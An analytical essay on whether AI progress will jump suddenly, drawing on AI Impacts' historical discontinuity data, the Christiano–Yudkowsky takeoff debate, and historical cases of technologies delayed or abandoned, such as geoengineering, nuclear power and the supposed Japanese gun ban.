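People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether its abilities will improve steadily or suddenly jump far above their previous trend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt one.

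Whether AI progress is sudden affects how people should respond to the risk. After a sudden jump, one company might have an advantage that no rival or government could match, and nobody would have had a weaker version of the dangerous system to learn from. AI Impacts, the research group that compiled the dataset of technological jumps, thinks that one party could probably gain a decisive advantage only if some measure of AI jumped a long way. If such jumps are very unlikely, preparing for that outcome matters less.

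Since future leaps in AI can't be counted yet, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) uses the frequency of leaps in older technologies as a baseline for AI, then adjusts it for what is known about AI in particular. Researchers can use the older cases to test the general claim that technologies fairly often leap decades ahead of trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

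The researchers start with a technology that might have jumped and choose a metric for it, such as the height of the tallest building. They collect the record values over time and decide whether the earlier trend looks more like a straight line or an exponential curve. For a straight line, the size of a jump is then:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / (old progress per year) − years since the last record

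In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They call a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large". A technology that stands still for a century and then catches up to its old trend all at once doesn't count, because the formula subtracts the century that passed.

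Finally, a researcher judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. If so, the jump is called "robust". AI Impacts (2019) added this step because a departure from a sparse or erratic trend isn't very surprising.

The telegraph cable that linked Britain and America in August 1858 shows how much the measured size of a technological jump depends on researchers' choices about how to measure it. Until then, every message crossed the Atlantic by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message, a length the researchers admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily, and puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of trend.

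A rough calculation shows how a figure like 2,085 years can arise. The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, or about six words an hour, so 140 characters (about 25 words) would have taken four hours. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, which implies a voyage of nine and a half days. If the crossing was 3,000 nautical miles, the ship carried the message at 13 knots and the cable carried it at 750. For that gain of 737 knots to equal about 2,085 years of progress, ship speeds must have been rising by roughly a third of a knot each year.

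That assumes speed rose in a straight line. A third of a knot is about 2.7% of 13 knots, and if ships had instead become 2.7% faster each year, they would have reached 750 knots in about 150 years. The jump is large either way, but the choice of curve changes its size more than tenfold.

The choice of metric matters even more, because the same cable can count as a jump of two thousand years or as part of a smooth trend. The cable was no improvement for a long letter, and it failed after six weeks. A working replacement took eight more years, and AI Impacts counts that as a second jump, of 1,335 years. But *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), also by AI Impacts, found no jump of even ten years since 1840 in the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance. The group warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they are unlikely to affect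 this conclusion.

### Ten events or eighty-eight jumps

Grace reported in April 2020 that the group had examined 37 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. They were:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
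- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials

Another five events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to seem remarkable.

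The project's main page gives much larger numbers, 88 jumps in 38 trends, but the two accounts agree. The main page counts jumps rather than events, and one event can produce a jump in several trends. The first non-stop flight, for example, broke the trend for carrying passengers across the Atlantic and the trend for carrying bombs.

| Size and clarity of jump | Events | Jumps in individual trends |
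|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 63 | 88 |
| A hundred years or more | 29 | 39 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 15 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more, robust | 10 | 14 |

Grace's 10, 5 and 48 events add up to the 63 in the table. Her post gives 37 trends at the start and 38 in the summary, but the difference is trivial.

The smaller numbers are the better guide to how often technologies leap, because many of the 88 jumps may come from poor records. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers suspect they don't know about the machines in between. Even the robust jumps depend on judgements, such as which curve to fit to past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships were growing along a line or an exponential curve. But warships of the period followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve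 that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and on that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Grace expects more work to change the list of ten, though she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three entries.

### What survives the selection rule

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, gathering about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It has not examined roughly fifty of them. The researchers say that this method skews the collection towards jumps, and that their figures give at most a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends.

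Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, so we can't conclude that 32% of all technologies do. But even in this sample, 26 trends had no such jump, which is fairly good evidence that most technologies never leap a century ahead. The researchers may have missed some jumps, though, because they studied some trends over short periods. Grace also says that they found many jumps where they weren't looking and that their deliberate searches weren't very effective. If so, the selection may have been less biased than they intended, and the true rate may not be far below 32%.

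The ten events are also existence proofs against anyone who says that technologies never leap far ahead of trend.

An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it produced a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not produce even ten years' worth of sudden progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which many people credit with transforming the American South, was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend by one measure, but cotton production was already growing as fast before it. People suggested these cases because they expected jumps, so the failures to find them are informative.

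Some patterns within the collection bear on AI more directly. The researchers sorted their metrics by whether they measured the main purpose of a product or only a feature of it, such as the size of a ship. Eleven of the 16 product features had a large jump, but none of the six metrics for a product's main performance did. The Paris Gun fits this pattern. It sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but its designers wanted to frighten Parisians, and they accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in return. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. This suggests that technologies improve more smoothly in the respects that people care about most, though six metrics is a very small number and several of the trends overlap. (The collection includes the heights of structures measured in four ways.)

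Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, 14 had a jump at the same time. She warns that this was a quick observation. It may partly reflect the method, since the first records after progress speeds up will usually be ahead of the old trend. It may also reflect the search for abrupt graphs, which would turn up both jumps and changes of rate.

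The Atlantic records show how a jump can come from steady progress in something else. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of ocean liners if it had been able to cross the ocean. Planes kept getting faster while their range grew, and when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once. Similarly, a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of knots to reach the far side of the Atlantic, and Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. AI might produce jumps in the same way if, for example, employers could only use it for a job once it was reliable enough to work unsupervised. People could anticipate such a jump by tracking the AI's reliability rather than counting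 the jobs it did.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors, he assumed, hadn't been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had shown jumps, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps (24% of the fifty technologies) as "big", including those in aviation, aluminium, radar and printing. He guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which gives four in fifty, or 8%.

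If we treat the fifty technologies as random draws and compare the two invented models, in which 10% and 40% of technologies jump, twelve jumps would favour the 40% model by about 3 to 1. Four jumps would favour the 10% model by about half a million to one. So selecting technologies at random doesn't help much if people haven't agreed on what counts as a jump.

Readers disputed several of Sempere's ratings. He had rated the transistor as a big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. One reader replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and another cited data showing that computing power per dollar grew at about the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere had also suggested that printing took off because Europeans applied a Chinese technique to a simpler alphabet. A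 reader answered that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and that Gutenberg's method of mass-producing type had no Chinese precedent. Printing may still have been a big jump even if Sempere's explanation is wrong. Removing only the transistor lowers the rate from 24% to 22%.

AI Impacts had also studied eight of the fifty, which allows a small check on Sempere's judgement. He had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. That is reasonably close to his guess of a third, but seven cases are too few to establish much. He suspected that someone interested in jumps would see too many of them, and he suggested pooling several people's judgements.

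It's also unclear what the fifty technologies are a sample of. The list includes perpetual motion machines, which can't have jumped because they have never worked. Its entries also vary in breadth, from "robotics", which covers dozens of technologies, to "condoms". A contributor to AI Impacts' study objected that a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24% of each, so breadth doesn't seem to explain his result.

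Another reader thought the whole approach was mistaken, because with enough archival work anyone can find a metric on which progress looks smooth. He proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as European ships were for the Aztecs. I think this is closer to what matters for AI risk, since smooth progress can still surprise a government that hasn't been tracking it. But nobody has counted past technologies in this way, and Sempere could fairly reply that some of his cases did overwhelm the other side. For example, German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed radar.

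### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in writing about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano had claimed in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that we would have very powerful AI before we had incredibly powerful AI. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that developers would be trying hard to make AI useful, and that things people try hard to improve usually improve gradually. He asked those who disagreed to name the historical examples that best supported their view.

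Yudkowsky named several examples of sudden jumps, including the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, and DeepMind's AI systems AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. He argued that an invention with nearly all the parts of a later one may have almost none of its effects. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies down if each generation of neutrons is 0.1% smaller than the last, but keeps growing if each is 0.1% larger. The Wrights' prototypes weren't planes that flew 80% slower than the final one. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and attracted a tenth of its transactions.

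Yudkowsky chose these cases because they were sudden, so they can show only that near-complete precursors don't always have proportionate effects. He complained that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the default without examining particular smooth cases, and that Christiano found a reason to put each sudden case in the wrong reference class. The complaint about the missing smooth cases seems fair. But Christiano's reason for setting aside cases like AlphaGo is testable, because he said that jumps are easier where people haven't yet spent much money, and a historian can check how much they had spent. AI Impacts' finding about features and main performance gives his view some support, though the researchers sorted their metrics after collecting the data.

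Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Explosives had become about four times as powerful per pound over a thousand years, and then the first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful per pound as the best earlier explosives. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so Christiano can say that the money arrived suddenly too. But he expected AI companies to have spent enormous sums well before AI became powerful enough to transform the world. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile doesn't explain how quickly the bomb was developed. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* notes that physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily in power over those years, each year would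 have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The discovery of a new source of energy contributed far more to that speed than the threshold at which a chain reaction starts.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky named a past technology whose history would have changed his mind, but both named developments in AI that would count against their views. Besides his prediction about the economy, Christiano said he would have been wrong if AI had transformed the world by 2025 on the scale of enclosing the sun in solar collectors. Yudkowsky said that a future Christiano described, in which spending on AI research reached trillions of dollars before the end, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. But Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Ordinary growth before then can't count against that expectation,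 so his view is much harder to test in time.

Two months later, in another conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned to play Atari games from very little experience. He said that if the report was true, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But he chose this test after seeing the result, so it doesn't count as a refuting condition. To his credit, two weeks earlier he had also pointed out a result that he thought was slight evidence for Christiano's view.

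In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, said that if one past technology in twenty had a sudden, large effect, he would start with a 5% probability for AI and change it as he learned more about AI. He compared this to doubting that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton in her house, then reconsidering after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky, replied that we can learn almost nothing about minds from the history of steam engines and telescopes. He said we already know that general intelligence can take over the world, because humans did, so relying on that history would be like standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

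Bensinger is right that good knowledge of a particular case should replace a general frequency. But Shah doubted that we have such knowledge about AI. He thought advanced AI would probably be a larger version of existing AI, and said he would give history less weight if advanced AI involved something as new as nuclear physics was in 1938. Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, took a position between them. He agreed that bridges and brains may have little in common, but thought history could still show how rarely people have great insights and how badly they misjudge new inventions. That seems right to me, since people will be building the AI.

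Sempere objected that 5% was far below the rate in his survey. The two rates are closer than they look, because his survey covers the whole history of each technology, while the argument about AI concerns a particular period. Sempere's own estimate was a 30% chance that AI would ever have a large, robust jump and, if so, a 2% chance of it each year. Together, these give about a 5.5% chance of a jump in a given decade. He said he hadn't reached these numbers in a principled way, and they shouldn't carry much weight.

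One reader of the conversation suggested why the atomic bomb was sudden and the steam engine wasn't. Physicists worked out the theory before they built the bomb, so they could calculate a nearly optimal design. Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698, but the theory of how efficient such engines could be didn't arrive until 1824, and engineers improved them by trial and error in the meantime. By this reasoning, AI would probably resemble steam, because its developers rely heavily on experiment. However, one of AI Impacts' ten events is a counterexample. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90.

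### Applying the method to AI

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI itself and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 that put them four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on only two years of earlier data.

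These results are less reassuring about AI than they seem, because the method measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, so a modest increase in height could easily put a building centuries ahead. AI improves so quickly that ten years of progress is an enormous amount. One reader of Sempere's survey, writing when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, calculated that a secret project that had spent $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much, would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing. Such a project would be extremely alarming, but it wouldn't count as even a moderate jump under AI Impacts' method.

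The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many tests of AI into one score, and it can serve as a worked example. Suppose the best score rose by 4.2 points in the fifteen months to June 2024, reaching 130.0, and then rose by another 5.9 points to 135.9 by September. These figures are provisional and need checking against Epoch's current table.

- old rate: 4.2 / 15 = 0.28 points a month
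- progress from June to September: 5.9 / 0.28 ≈ 21 months
- jump: 21 − 3 = 18 months

So the best system would have been about a year and a half ahead of trend. To reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, the score would have had to rise by more than 34 points in those three months.

Fifteen months is a very short baseline. If the old rate had been twice as high, the same rise would have put the best system only seven or eight months ahead. A few records can't establish the trend, so it would be hard to call this jump robust. A jump in one ability can also fail to show up in a single score. Sempere's readers disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, partly for this reason. One pointed out that it had improved at predicting text about as much as researchers expected from its size, and another replied that it could still have jumped in reasoning or writing code. For AI risk, a jump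 in any dangerous ability matters, even if the average rises smoothly.

In September 2024, nobody could have told from these scores whether they showed a single jump or the start of a faster trend, but later scores make it possible to tell. The best score would have reached about 143 by September 2026 if progress had returned to 0.28 points a month, and about 160 if it had continued at one point a month.

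The faster trend would leave people much less time to prepare. A single jump takes away eighteen months once, whereas at a point a month, each year brings more than three and a half years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' researchers would eventually treat the faster rate as the new trend, and their method would then find no jumps.

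## Technologies that were held back as a test of inevitability

A government or company that feared a sudden leap in AI could decline to build the system that would cause it. Many people in the field think this would be pointless because somebody else would build the system anyway. They are usually relying on a general claim that new technologies are inevitable. The history of technologies that people delayed, banned or abandoned may be able to test that claim, depending on how specific it is about timing.

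### Eventually, or as soon as it pays

The best-known claim of this kind is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If they neglect a line of research, they may still reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected work so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

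Bostrom points out that the conjecture isn't true by definition and could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues.

Neither of these has a date. If nobody has built a certain machine after fifty years of trying to prevent it, a defender of the conjecture can say that fifty years is a short time, and can say the same after five hundred. The conjecture also assumes that development continues, so a collapse of research everywhere wouldn't refute it. And it is about capabilities, not particular machines, so giving up airships doesn't count against it as long as people can cross the ocean by plane. A fifty-year delay is therefore about as probable if the conjecture is true as if it is false, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

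In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, notes that Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s and that engineers had built most of it by 1991. The conjecture allows for long delays, so this counts as a success even though it took about 170 years and Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts. Sandberg concedes that nobody could build every possible machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. He finds this objection uninteresting because he cares about whether an advanced civilisation could get a significant capability if someone wanted it. But this makes the conjecture even harder to refute, because its defenders can say of any missing technology that nobody wanted it.

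Bostrom's conjecture is about the whole future of humanity, so none of this is a serious fault in it. But governments can't use it to determine whether they could hold AI back for fifty years. Bostrom also says that people who obtain a capability needn't use it.

The stronger claim is that competitors will always build what is useful to them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a version of it in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. They argue that people can put up barriers, but that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead them to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose.

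Barnett and colleagues allow for delay, so part of their view is as hard to refute as Bostrom's, but the rest is easier to refute. If people hold one technology back for decades while others advance, the order in which they arrive changes. Historical cases could also count against their claims that inventions routinely appear soon after they become possible and that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

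Their own evidence consists mainly of inventions that several people made at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. But a list of inventions can include only things that somebody invented, so it leaves out any device that dozens of people could have made but none did. Barnett asked people who use analogies to search for all the relevant examples, and here that would mean looking for those missing devices.

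### Maas and the unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has been looking for cases of technologies that were held back. In online comments, he said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation. He rated each on how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to advanced AI, and he acknowledged that the ratings were subjective.

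*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, describes several technologies that were delayed or abandoned. Weavers had worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. The English went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

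These cases test different claims. Maas attributes the late invention of the flying shuttle to people failing to see the opportunity, and nobody was holding it back. The delay is still evidence against the claim that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, but it doesn't show whether a government could stop an invention on purpose. The abandoned weapons programmes bear on that question more directly, provided the governments could have built the weapons and had reason to want them.

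Maas thinks technologies have been held back more often than it appears, because people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while weapons that nobody built are mentioned only in footnotes, if records of them exist at all. People may not realise that a technology absent today was ever a serious option. When they do know that a state gave one up, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to develop it.

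Maas is probably right that unbuilt technologies leave fewer traces, but so do ideas that engineers dropped after a month because the prototype failed, and there must be a great many of those. A complete archive would add cases of both restraint and technical failure, and nobody knows in what proportion. Maas also says that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest. Checking that would require knowing how many tempting technologies there were.

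Maas doesn't claim that his cases make restraint over AI likely. In the Verfassungsblog essay he says that states and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain reward, and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped when one institution controlled the whole effort, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI, and that AI lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons. He recommends studying restraint as a backup, in case safety ever requires it.

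### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts began a narrower collection with its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about downsides "that wouldn't directly affect that actor". The collection's index, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, uses a looser definition, in which the downsides are "not imminently accruing to the decision-maker". A company that gives up a product for fear that it will ruin everyone, itself included, in thirty years would meet the second definition but arguably not the first.

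Either wording excludes much of what people call resistance to technology. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr traces such resistance to vested interests whose assets a new technique threatens and to intellectuals who object on principle. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, which Sandberg attributes largely to lobbying by dairy farmers. The farmers were protecting their own income, so the ban wouldn't qualify.

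The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to study. Cases picked this way can't show how often people resist temptation, but the researchers only want to learn what circumstances make resistance possible.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. One is on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. The estimated benefit is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and the cost is $1 billion to $10 billion. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a country that paid for it alone would break even if it received 1% of the benefit. Several countries are big enough to receive that share, but none has tried geoengineering.

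Timing is part of the explanation. The benefit figure is for the middle of this century, and because the particles would act within months or years, a government loses little by waiting until warming does it more harm. AI Impacts accepts this as a reason why nobody has deployed geoengineering, but timing doesn't explain why there has been so little research. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, and small campaigning groups stopped experiments. The groups argued, among other things, that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, which was true partly because they had stopped the experiments. The taboo weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within about two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

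Heninger's second case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. AI Impacts estimates that some countries have lost billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by burning other fuels instead. Before about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of total nuclear capacity. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply.

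The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. Ethics boards and medical norms stood in the way. AI Impacts notes that regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get very little credit when it goes well.

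Of the technologies that were held back, challenge trials were the most clearly practical, since researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, on 25 different pathogens. It is much less clear that anyone was tempted to use them to get a vaccine sooner. Pfizer could probably have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived two months later, and most of the gain from an earlier vaccine would have gone to people who didn't fall ill. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt its cases, and estimates the real temptation at between $10 billion and $1 trillion.

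The Pfizer case also shows that the definition works only if one first says which actor is resisting. AI Impacts suspects that a company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. If so, the downside would have affected Pfizer directly, and Pfizer was merely avoiding punishment, while society resisted the temptation out of concern for the volunteers.

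Defenders of the stronger claim about inevitability could reply that challenge trials weren't useful to Pfizer once the punishment is taken into account, so Pfizer did what the claim predicts. But anyone who says this concedes that technologies can be held back in practice, because laws and social norms can then make almost any technology useless to a company.

AI Impacts expects that the power of social norms is the lesson most likely to apply to AI, but it has some large reservations. The taboo on geoengineering took hold before many scientists had built careers on it, which is no longer possible for a taboo on AI. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but they may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a ban that stops most of them removes most of the danger.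 But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban only as effective as the rules on nuclear power would be inadequate.

### Substitutes and slow rewards

Barnett and colleagues also discuss nuclear power, but think it proves little because coal, oil, gas and dams can replace it at nearly the same price. They say the true test is a technology that nothing can replace, and choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning seems to them a genuine counterexample, but they say it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

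Both qualifications are reasonable, because a historian can check whether a technology had substitutes and how soon it would have brought an advantage without knowing whether people gave it up. Sandberg likewise attributes the success of the bans on cloning to very low demand. But the qualifications narrow the claim from technology in general to technologies that bring a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute, and there can't have been many of those. Barnett and colleagues add the printing press, British industrial machinery and strong encryption to their list of failed controls, but they don't say how they chose these examples, and they mention no technology that met their conditions and was successfully controlled.

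Nuclear weapons also count for or against inevitability depending on the claim being tested. Someone built them, so they don't support the view that the world could have gone without them. Yet most of the states that started or considered a programme stopped, which counts against the claim that *each* competitor builds what is useful to it. Some of those states, however, were protected by an ally's weapons, which are a kind of substitute for having their own.

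If substitutes do make restraint easier, people who want to prevent one kind of AI could try developing another. The Cosmos Institute proposes this in a reply to the Mechanize essay, calling for an AI equivalent of renewable energy that would let people have a transformative technology while keeping the future human.

Sandberg's own survey of bans suggests that they work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Blinding lasers may be the most encouraging example. States agreed to ban them in 1995, when production seemed imminent but before any army had used them in battle. However, armies have shown little interest in them since, and have developed related weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors. Sandberg concludes that no ban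 has been watertight, which is alarming to anyone who believes a single leak would be fatal, but less so to someone who wants a few decades' delay.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from the early seventeenth century to the 1860s. If it happened, the ban would be a very strong case, because guns were useful, the Japanese knew how to make them, and the ban would have lasted for generations.

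The story comes mostly from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, lupusyonderboy admiringly quotes Perrin's thesis that a technically advanced country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded. *Part 4* describes how the government did it. From 1607, gunsmiths had to move to one town and get official approval for every order. The official in charge approved almost no orders except the shogun's own, and the shogun paid the gunsmiths to stay idle. In 1673 the government was ordering 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next.

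Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that historians who have worked in Japanese archives reject Perrin's account as unsupported by the evidence. The Sword Hunt of 1588 ordered peasants to hand in all their weapons, including firearms, but its second article mentioned only swords, and officials mainly wanted to stop peasants from wearing swords, which marked the warrior class. Peasants went on owning guns, often more than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of peasants' guns rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. Villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns for 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836.

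The historian David Howell explains how Japan could have so many guns and still be peaceful. According to the Samurai Archives summary of his work, country people came to regard guns less as weapons than as farm equipment, which they needed against wild boar. Regulation of peasants' guns began only in 1657, and hunters and farmers with a pest problem could keep theirs. Officials classified guns by their use, even when the guns were physically identical. Howell finds that villagers came to see guns as weapons again only from the 1840s, when they began to fear masterless samurai and other armed strangers.

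So Japan didn't give up the gun, and the 250-year ban should come off the list. A weaker claim may still hold, because the shoguns seem to have kept tight control over manufacture and nobody in Japan had much reason to spend money on better military guns during two centuries of peace. But the case is a poor test of what competitors do, because the shogunate had defeated its rivals at home and faced little pressure from abroad. It also wouldn't meet AI Impacts' definition even if Perrin had been right, because a ruler who disarms his subjects so that they can't overthrow him is worried about a downside that affects him directly.

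The story that Japan gave up guns spread because it suited people with very different views. Perrin used it to encourage those who hoped to control nuclear weapons. Enomoto finds it in work by scholars who favour gun control and by David Kopel, an American gun rights advocate who argued that Japan could disarm its people only because it was a dictatorship. They all explained why the Japanese had given up guns without checking whether this had happened.

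Something similar may have happened with other famous bans. Sandberg says there is little evidence that the Ottoman Empire comprehensively banned printing for three centuries, and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain why the empire seemed backward.

### Electric cars and the battery

Maas also cites the electric car, which he says held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. He attributes its decline to taste, since drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. If he is right, a society can abandon a good technology for reasons that have little to do with engineering.

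The obvious rival explanation is the battery. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, while a kilogram of lead battery in 1900 stored perhaps 25. If an early engine turned only a seventh of the petrol's energy into motion, it still delivered around 1,700 watt-hours per kilogram of petrol, roughly seventy times as much as the battery. This comparison slightly overstates petrol's advantage because it leaves out the weight of the engine. A driver could also refill a petrol tank in minutes in a remote village, while an electric car had to stand for hours at a charging point.

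Taste and engineering are also hard to separate here. Early electric cars were suited to short trips and didn't need to be cranked by hand, and manufacturers advertised them to women in cities for those reasons. Their feminine reputation may have come partly from the battery's limits. The wish to go touring was also a matter of taste, but it hurt electric cars only because they couldn't go far.

Two historians argue that the battery was not the only reason electric cars lost to petrol cars. David Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), studied the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran fleets of electric cabs in American cities and looked after their batteries at central stations, so customers never had to worry about charging. Kirsch argues that the company's failure owed a lot to business decisions, and that electric vehicles could have kept a place in cities while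 petrol cars served the countryside. Gijs Mom, in *The Electric Vehicle* (2004), emphasises that early motorists wanted adventure as much as transport. He also shows how petrol cars adopted comforts that had made electric cars attractive, such as the electric starter.

Jobs where range hardly mattered offer one way to weigh these explanations. British dairies used electric milk floats for much of the twentieth century, on short rounds with constant stops, and many men drove them. This fits the battery explanation well, but it also supports Kirsch's view that electric vehicles could have kept a larger share of city traffic than they did.

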